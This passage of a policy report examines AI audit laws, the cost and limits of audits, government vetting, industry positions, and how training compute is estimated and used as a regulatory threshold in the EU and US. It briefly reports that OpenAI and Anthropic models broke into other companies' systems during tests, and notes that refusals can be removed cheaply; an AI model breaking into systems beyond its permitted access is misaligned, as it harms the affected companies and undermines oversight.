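One auditor, FTI Consulting, did better under the same law. In the first round it gave negative opinions on X's risk assessments even though the Commission was investigating them. X may also simply have been worse than its rivals, as Holznagel allows. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and then hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its opinion on the points under investigation. In 2026 FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and found that AliExpress hadn't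 shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe goods were effective. KPMG had audited AliExpress in the first round, so platforms that change auditors don't always end up with a gentler one.

The European audits therefore support only a weak form of the claim that audits find things that matter. The public learned what Facebook means by "frequently", and FTI documented real failures. But the same statute produced both FTI's audit of X and EY's audit of YouTube, so a legal duty to have an audit doesn't ensure a thorough one. The trial in Gujarat suggests that legislators could make thorough audits more likely by not letting clients choose or pay their auditors. They could also forbid auditors from skipping whatever a regulator is investigating, which would cost almost nothing.

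### Cost, delay and false reassurance

The cost of audits is a weak objection if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year on audits, including their own staff's time, or $50 million in total. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the audits break even if they reduce its yearly probability by one in 200,000 ($50 million / $10 trillion).

Delay can cost more. If a model would bring $50 billion of benefit a year and an audit delayed it by a month, the loss would be about $4 billion, and the audit would have to cut the probability by about one in 2,400 to justify the delay. Anyone who thinks the danger is real may still accept that trade, but the auditor would have to be fairly good at catching dangerous models. This objection applies to checks required before release. The annual audit in Illinois covers the past year, so it needn't delay any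 launch.

These sums assume that audits lower the risk. An audit that made people trust a dangerous model could raise it, and a rise of one in 200,000 would add $50 million a year in expected harm, on top of the fees. People can easily misread what an audit means, as happened in New York. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage saying the law would make companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", when an employer could comply by publishing a terrible ratio.

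The usual reply is that auditors should state prominently what they didn't examine, as EY did for YouTube's algorithms. That helps specialists, but few customers will read far enough into an audit report to see it. A better safeguard is to publish individual findings without an overall pass, because learning that a company ran four of its five promised tests won't reassure anyone much.

Mandatory audits could also put competitors at a disadvantage. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI supports mandatory checks partly for business reasons as well as safety, because large, well-funded companies can most easily afford them and cheap Chinese open-weight models might lose access to the American market. The revenue and spending tests in the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act partly address this by exempting small start-ups. But a mid-sized developer just over the threshold pays about as much as a company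 fifty times its size. A company can also profit from a good rule, so OpenAI's business interests are only weak evidence against mandatory audits.

### Government vetting and lawsuits

Sexton would go further than any audit law and require every frontier model to pass a review before release, as a new medicine must. None of the American audit laws and bills requires this. Sexton criticizes the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone, public or private, to decide before launch whether a model should be blocked.

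CAISI could make that decision. As part of the Commerce Department, it could use classified information more easily than a private firm, and it has no client to please. But it lacks the money. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, which would buy at most fifteen moderate-assurance audits at commercial prices. He wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. That sum is small compared with the revenue of the companies CAISI would examine, so the current budget is a reason to fund a government tester rather than do without one.

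The worries about speed and politics are harder to answer. Developers release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years. An agency with the power to block releases could also use it for the wrong reasons, and the Fable 5 directive makes that fear hard to dismiss. Licensed private verifiers might be quicker and more independent of the White House, but developers would pay them, and the Commerce Secretary would still make the final decision. Sexton doesn't choose between an agency and private verifiers, and thinks either would improve on the present arrangement.

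The claim that private auditors do the job better than government testers is therefore the weakest of the five. Private auditors are probably better at the slow work of reading records and interviewing staff, which needs many people and no classified information, but government testers can better judge whether a model gives real help with a weapon. A legislature could require both private audits and government testing.

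If lawsuits were the only safeguard, developers would decide for themselves how to be safe and pay damages if they failed. This works reasonably well for ordinary accidents, but not for a catastrophe. Neither the developer nor an insurer could cover more than a fraction of the damage, and the victims would have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they had never seen. An audit done before the harm would give them some of that proof.

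### Who supports what

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois Act and California's two auditor laws, and both want a federal standard. They differ on how much power an audit should give the government. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares policy papers that the two companies published in 2026. Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and wanted pooled funding, safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators, and a government able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. Under OpenAI's plan, developers would hire their own auditors and the government would have only an advisory role. OpenAI later supported the FRONTIER Act's verifier requirement, but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

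| | Compulsory outside checks? | Who would do them | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, preferably under federal law | CAISI before release, and auditors the developer hires | Government would only advise |
| Anthropic | Yes | Qualified independent evaluators | Government could block or deter release |
| Trump administration | No | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None in the June order, but it used export controls on Fable 5 |
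| Fathom | Yes for catastrophic risks, voluntary for ordinary harms | Licensed private verifiers | Yes, with the details open to debate |
| Third Way (Sexton's memo) | Yes | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | Yes, for any model that fails |

The main opposition comes from business groups. MLex reports that BSA, a software industry association, argues that AI standards are still developing and that California's separate regime adds to the fragmentation. The Center for Democracy and Technology is friendlier to outside assessment but points out that people disagree even about what the key risks are. Waiting for standards to settle also has a drawback, since the European auditors' vague methods became visible only after they had to publish reports.

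Joseph Miller, the founder of PauseAI UK, told CBS News that AI companies probably won't take strong enough measures "without the government stepping in". An audit law would be a form of government intervention, but it wouldn't give campaigners like Miller the pause they want, because a developer can pass every audit and go on building more capable models as fast as before.

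## How training compute is measured and reported to governments

Developers that pass their audits can keep building larger models, and training compute is the usual measure of that growth. Developers have to estimate the total because no instrument in a data centre displays it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to do this, one based on the chips and one based on the model. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets and intends to enforce the EU AI Act, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

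### Estimating from the chips

The hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the most FLOP/s a chip could reach in theory. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. It is well below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. (Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 0.989 × 10^15.) Together the chips do 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The training run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just under three days. It reaches 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws, after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

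Utilisation is the easiest of the four numbers to get wrong. If the chips ran at 30%, the 29-day run used 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and if they ran at 50%, it used 1.25 × 10^26. A developer can calculate utilisation from its logs after the run, but before the run it has to guess from experience.

A chip can also have more than one peak speed, so using the wrong one can give a misleading total. Many chips do about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers, and manufacturers sometimes advertise a higher speed that applies only when the chip can skip multiplications by zero. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer therefore has to use the peak speed for the kind of arithmetic it did, or its total could be wrong by a factor of two.

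### Estimating from the model

The other estimate needs the number of *parameters*, which for this purpose are the model's weights, and the number of *tokens* in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. For a standard language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from what happens to each weight as the model processes one token:

- In the *forward pass*, the model predicts the next token. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations.
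- In the *backward pass*, the training program works back through the network to find what caused the error in the prediction. It does one calculation to find how the weight should change and another to pass the error back to the previous layer. Each takes a multiplication and an addition, which makes four more operations.

The program then adjusts the weights once per large batch of tokens, so the adjustment adds almost no computation per token.

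A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 4% below the American threshold, but the estimate is too imprecise to show which side of the threshold the model is on. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the true figure could be between 6.7 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26. The same uncertainty applies at the EU threshold to any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25.

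The formula also assumes a *dense* model, one that uses every weight on every token. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only part of the network, so the developer should count only the weights that each token uses. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion of them for each token, its training would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just below the EU threshold as well.

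Two honest estimates of the same training run can differ by a third. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per weight and token, so the chips do eight instead of six. For the dense model, an estimate based on chip usage would then be 1.28 × 10^26 FLOP, while one based on the number of weights and tokens would be 9.6 × 10^25. The Commission lets developers leave out the repeated work, but someone who knew only how much the chips had been used couldn't subtract it.

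### What counts as training

Both calculations above cover only *pre-training*, the long initial run on a huge body of data. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what does and doesn't count.

| Use of compute | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's weights | Yes |
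| Generating private synthetic data (training data that an AI model writes), including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is open to the public | No |
| Testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching the staff something | No |
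| Training a separate parent model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores the main model's answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The list doesn't mention *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its successful methods more likely. The training clearly counts, because it changes the weights. The attempts, including those the developer discards, presumably count as private synthetic data, because the model wrote them for its own training.

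Whether a company counts discarded attempts can decide whether a law applies. Suppose the dense model generates 10^13 tokens of attempts and the company trains it on the best tenth. Generating the attempts requires only the forward pass, so it takes 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the best tenth takes another 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. With pre-training, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold, but it falls to 9.9 × 10^25, below the threshold, if the company counts only the attempts it kept. California's SB 53 counts the original run and the developer's later training, so a company there could argue that generating discarded attempts isn't training.

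Failed runs are easier to account for, at least in principle. Suppose the company trains for ten days, finds a fault in its data and restarts from scratch. On the 100,000 chips, those ten days used about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU threshold. But the final model uses nothing from that run except what the staff learned, so by the Commission's reasoning the compute doesn't count. If the company instead resumes from a copy saved on the sixth day, the first six days count, because the final model was trained from those weights. The guidelines don't cover the four lost days, though the same reasoning would exclude them.

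A developer can also merge models, for example by averaging their weights. If each of two models took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and passes the EU threshold, although neither original did. If both are fine-tuned versions of one earlier model, adding their totals would count the earlier training twice. The guidelines don't address this case, but counting the earlier training once seems right, since the developer did it only once.

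The exemption for distillation can leave out most of the compute behind a model. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model, keep it unreleased, and train a smaller model on its answers. The smaller model's total would include the compute used to generate those private answers, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent. That total might stay under 10^25 FLOP even if the smaller model had many of the parent's abilities.

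### Changes made by another company

Companies often fine-tune models that someone else trained. The Commission treats all later training by the original developer as part of the same model, but it needed a separate rule for other companies because it didn't want every small business that adapts a model to take on a frontier developer's duties.

It settled on one third. A company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for the result, as its *provider*, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification has to exceed 10^25. The company may not know the original figure and may be unable to estimate it. In that case it uses a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is already in the Act's highest-risk class. (For other general-purpose models the substitute is a third of 10^23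 FLOP, the rough level at which the Commission starts to consider a model general-purpose at all.)

A new provider's basic duties, such as technical documentation, cover only the modification. But if the original model was in the highest-risk class, the new provider must also notify the Commission and meet the full safety duties for the modified model.

The Commission set the threshold for modifications at a third of the original model's training compute, rather than at a fixed amount, because larger models need more compute to learn from the same amount of new data. It admits that few modifications currently meet this threshold. The rule also leaves a gap near the EU threshold for original models. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the EU threshold, but neither company would normally have to report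 it, because the second added less than a third and the first did no more training. Compute is also a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is, since removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the original training compute. The one-third figure is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission could depart from it in such cases.

### The EU's notification duty

The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

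Under the Act's current text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers book chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts. The company with 100,000 chips and a 29-day plan would know before training began that it would exceed 10^25. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before its release. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total while the model is in use, because later training may push it over.

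The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider calculated it. An estimate with a 30% margin of error is not that precise, so officials may learn more from the explanation than from the number.

The duty applies to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. The Commission also counts models that a company uses only internally if they are essential to a service it provides to others or affect people's rights in the EU. A model used purely for its developer's own research would apparently fall outside the duty, however much compute went into it.

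A provider can argue in its notice that the model is an exception because it lacks high-impact capabilities, using evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the safety duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Good safeguards do not exempt a powerful model, because the Commission regards them as a way of meeting the duties. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time, so a model only slightly above 10^25 should have a stronger case as those models improve. After the Commission accepts an argument, the provider has to notify it again if the facts change substantially.

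The Commission can also put a model in the systemic-risk class even if the provider hasn't notified it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. If a provider fails to give a required notice, the safety duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

The Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections, but doesn't require it to publish providers' notices. The Commission says in a Q&A on enforcement that the AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025, but it doesn't say how many models they have reported.

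### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish anyone for ignoring it until 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duty took effect, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office can now demand documents and information. If those aren't enough, it can test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

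The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these fail. It may have little choice because, according to Christoph, the unit that supervises the most advanced models is small. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered security, outside testing of models and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

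In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents that summer in which their models broke into other companies' systems during tests. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

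None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute, perhaps because the notices are working or because the AI Office has more urgent concerns. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, so officials evidently have some idea of which models belong in that class. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That should be less of a problem for compute notices, because a company has to plan and pay for a month of training on 100,000 chips.

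### The American system that lapsed

The United States started earlier and asked for more. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, told the Commerce Department to begin requiring reports within 90 days. Companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, the most powerful models had to report on three matters:

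- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how they protected those
- the results of *red-team tests*, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response

Until the government issued guidance on testing, developers had to report the results of any tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find flaws in software, use software or other tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

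The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if it was in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP/s. The 100,000 chips in the example have exactly that capacity (100,000 × 10^15), so their owner would have had to report them even if it never trained a large model.

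A foreign developer could rent a cluster instead of owning one. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, including those who rented through a foreign reseller.

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, sent a compulsory survey to the developers it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence.

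The BIS proposal would have required a company to email the agency every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions on the same subjects as the executive order, including the weights and the test results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

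BIS estimated that at most 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that all the new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Shared among 15 companies, that is roughly two months' work for one person at each, a small burden for a business that can afford 100,000 chips. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) gives the maximum penalty as a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine would have been trivial for a frontier developer, though the prison term might have worried its executives.

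The BIS draft was looser than the EU guidelines about what to count. Its threshold applied to a "training run", while the executive order's applied to the total compute used to train a model. A company that trained one model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each might have argued that neither stage was reportable. BIS also raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster to 300 gigabits per second. It dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, which would have made it harder for companies to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between sites.

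Neither document explicitly asked for a model's exact compute total. From a notice, BIS would have learned that a run was above 10^26, but not by how much. BIS could have asked for the total, since its list of subjects was open-ended, or estimated it. Cluster owners had to report their clusters' capacity, so an official who also learned how long a run had lasted could have estimated its compute by guessing the utilisation. The government had to keep the answers confidential, so the public would not have seen them.

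President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), before BIS had finalized its rule.

### What American law requires now

No American law currently appears to require developers to report how much compute they use to train a model. California, New York and Illinois use 10^26 FLOP only to decide which companies their laws cover, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. Illinois will come closest to disclosure in 2027, when its emergency management agency starts publishing the names of large frontier developers that have filed their statements. Readers will be able to infer that each of those companies has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but not how much more.

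A developer that sells the same model in Europe must report the model's training compute to the EU, but doesn't have to report it to any of those states. The current federal scheme doesn't even use compute as a threshold, since the White House order of June 2026 sorts models by their hacking ability.

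## Whether training compute is a good trigger for oversight

Much of the case for using training compute as a trigger for oversight is that developers can estimate it while they are still planning a model, whereas a test of hacking ability requires a model that already exists.

### The case for counting operations

Two studies that share a main title make the fullest case: Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the EU's Joint Research Centre. (Lennart Heim worked on both, so they aren't independent.) Their argument has four premises:

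1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
2. More capable models tend to be more dangerous, because people can misuse them for worse things and rely on them more heavily.
3. Developers can count compute and estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without learning how the model works.
4. Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms.

The evidence for the first premise is good, at least among models built with similar methods. Epoch AI took models with known training compute, hid one model's figure at a time, and estimated it from benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is tolerable when the thresholds in use are a factor of ten apart. But Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

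The second premise is weaker. Training compute correlates with how well a model predicts the next word, which correlates with the model's abilities, and those abilities correlate with the risk it poses. Heim and Koessler admit that every link is imperfect. If each correlation were 0.8 and compute were related to risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8^3). Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

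Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as an "initial filter" that determines which models developers must report to a government and test. The test results should then determine which safeguards a model needs. They add that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, and that more burdensome ones need a better measure. By that standard, a compute threshold is a good trigger for notifying the European Commission but a less suitable one for a yearly audit.

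### Better methods need less compute

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, was an early critic of the thresholds, calling them shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker also objected that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights but scored well below a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. That comparison is limited evidence against compute thresholds, because a small model trained on far more data can use as much compute as a large one. But developers do need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability.

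Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed to reach a given AI capability is falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a higher estimate. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a much lower one, which leaves out gains from better data.

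| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Better algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | About 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), as reported by MIRI | The long initial training run, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | About 2 years |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | 1 year (range 7 months to 3.3 years) |
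| MIRI | All training, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

The last column gives the time it takes for an ability that once needed 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, to need only 10^25.

Epoch AI finds that the price of using a model of fixed ability has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites drops of 3-fold and 25-fold for two sets of mathematics problems. These figures also reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers. A company could train an enormous model to produce a small one that is cheap to use, so the price per use would fall while the company's total training compute rose. It would therefore be a mistake to use price figures to estimate how fast a compute threshold becomes outdated.

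Efficiency gains may also be smaller for developers with little compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, the researchers could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year, and much of the rest appeared only in large training runs. This strengthens the case for thresholds, because a group with few chips can't benefit fully from large companies' methods. But better data may help small developers more, and Epoch AI suspects that data explains most of the progress.

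Defenders of thresholds reply that the largest developers use what they save to train bigger models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The first model with a new and dangerous ability will therefore probably be well above a fixed threshold.

Whether that reply is good enough depends on the threshold's purpose. A government that wants to see new abilities when they first appear can keep the threshold fixed, or even raise it. If it wants to know about every model able to help with a biological weapon, it has to lower the threshold each year and supervise more and more developers. Erben and colleagues choose the first aim and would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The drawback is that oversight of the frontier gives only a short warning. In *Top 10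 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects abilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects that thresholds give developers another reason to economise on compute. They do, but chips are already so expensive that the added incentive is probably small. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under the American threshold would also make a model only slightly less capable, so this kind of evasion matters only for models near the threshold.

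### Extra computation when someone uses the model

Training compute also doesn't measure what a model gains from working longer on each problem. Suppose a model solves a programming task in 5% of its attempts, and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, with no change in training compute.

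*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. None of the threshold rules it reviews, including the EU AI Act, attaches any duty to the computation a model uses to answer.

This substitution has limits. The 50 attempts help only if something can identify the right one, which is easy when the attempts are computer programs and much harder when they are untried laboratory procedures. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) describe a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of the computation used, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. They also note that earlier models were too weak to benefit much from extra attempts. Training therefore still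 affects how much a model can achieve by working longer, but a training compute threshold set for models that answer immediately will be too high for models that work longer.

Part of the problem is deciding which computation to count, and that is easier to fix. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised governments to count only pre-training, because later training usually added about 1%. DeepSeek then spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training, and in 2025 Erben, Heim and colleagues recommended counting all computation that directly changes the weights. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Both the Commission's guidelines and the FRONTIER Act count later training, but neither counts the computation used when customers run the model.

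Ansari still considers training compute a useful first screen, and wants added duties on those who run the models. Heim and Koessler took a similar position in 2024. The disagreement is now mostly about what should follow the screen.

### A small model with a very large teacher

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then distils it into a smaller one. Epoch AI cites an early language model, DistilBERT, that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities while using 3% of the compute. At that ratio the small model would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. (DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, so the ratio is only illustrative.)

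The EU can still catch a small model that is unusually capable, because the Commission can also classify models using benchmarks and other indicators, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. But officials would first have to learn how capable the model was, and the compute threshold exists partly so that they don't have to check.

In the United States, oversight of a small distilled model depends on who distilled it. If the same company trained the larger original model, it is already a frontier developer and could face an audit. But the US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act requires the company's safety framework to cover only its frontier models, and the distilled model isn't one. If a second company distilled the model from the first company's published answers and trained nothing larger, the second company has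 no duties. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the legislature later removed the provision.

This is a serious failure, because the small model may be nearly as dangerous as its teacher and is cheaper to run. Counting all of the teacher's compute would cover the small model, but it would also cover every minor model that a frontier developer distils for phones. A narrower rule would require frontier developers to test their distilled models for the same dangerous abilities as the originals, but it still would not cover the second company.

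Specialised models also fall below the threshold. Epoch AI searched for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none. President Biden's order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the later state laws have only the general one.

### A large model that disappoints

Training compute can also overstate a model's capability, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times the EU threshold. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model released in October 2024.

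In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks and very likely used less training compute. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that new post-training methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI was short of time, so it applied them to a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would need more than GPT-4.5.

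Covering a weak model does little harm if the duty is light. In the EU, the developer has to send a notice and can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. A $1 million audit of a mediocre model is harder to justify, though the revenue tests in the American laws ensure that the company can afford it. Missing a dangerous model is much worse than covering a weak one, so the distilled model is a stronger argument against relying on compute than GPT-4.5 is.

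### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 contains 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 were probably below that figure, but Epoch AI couldn't rule them out. It put only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) above 10^26. It has since named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI inferred several of the list's figures from benchmark scores, so using those figures as evidence that compute predicts ability would be circular.

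The best guide to how many models now exceed 10^26 FLOP is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025). It projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and over 200 by 2030. These figures count each large training run once, however many versions the developer releases.

The EU threshold is going out of date fastest. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would take up the time of a limited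 number of officials.

A fixed compute threshold also stops exempting small firms as computation gets cheaper. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million at a fairly low chip rental price. If the computation chips provide per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, as Epoch AI reports it has since 2023, the same training run would cost under $10 million by 2029.

One remedy is to adjust the threshold as the largest models grow. Hooker would set it at a percentile of each year's models and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Erben and colleagues suggest, among other options, a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run, which would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if that run is Grok 4's. Either rule would keep the number of covered models manageable, but developers would need to know the threshold in advance, and regulators would need to know how much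 compute the largest runs used.

Raising the threshold every year would also let dangerous models fall outside oversight sooner. If the threshold rises fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold, a developer could match a model that is exactly at this year's threshold by using one fiftieth of next year's threshold.

### Other triggers

| Trigger | Known before training? | Catches a distilled model? | Main weakness |
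|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | Usually not | Only a crude guide to danger |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, if someone tests it | Slow, costly and open to manipulation |
| Revenue or development spending | Yes | Only if its developer is large | Reveals nothing about a particular model |
| Designation by a regulator | Sometimes | Yes, if the regulator notices | Unpredictable, and open to political misuse |
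| Duties on the whole company | Yes | Yes, if the company is covered | Misses dangerous newcomers |

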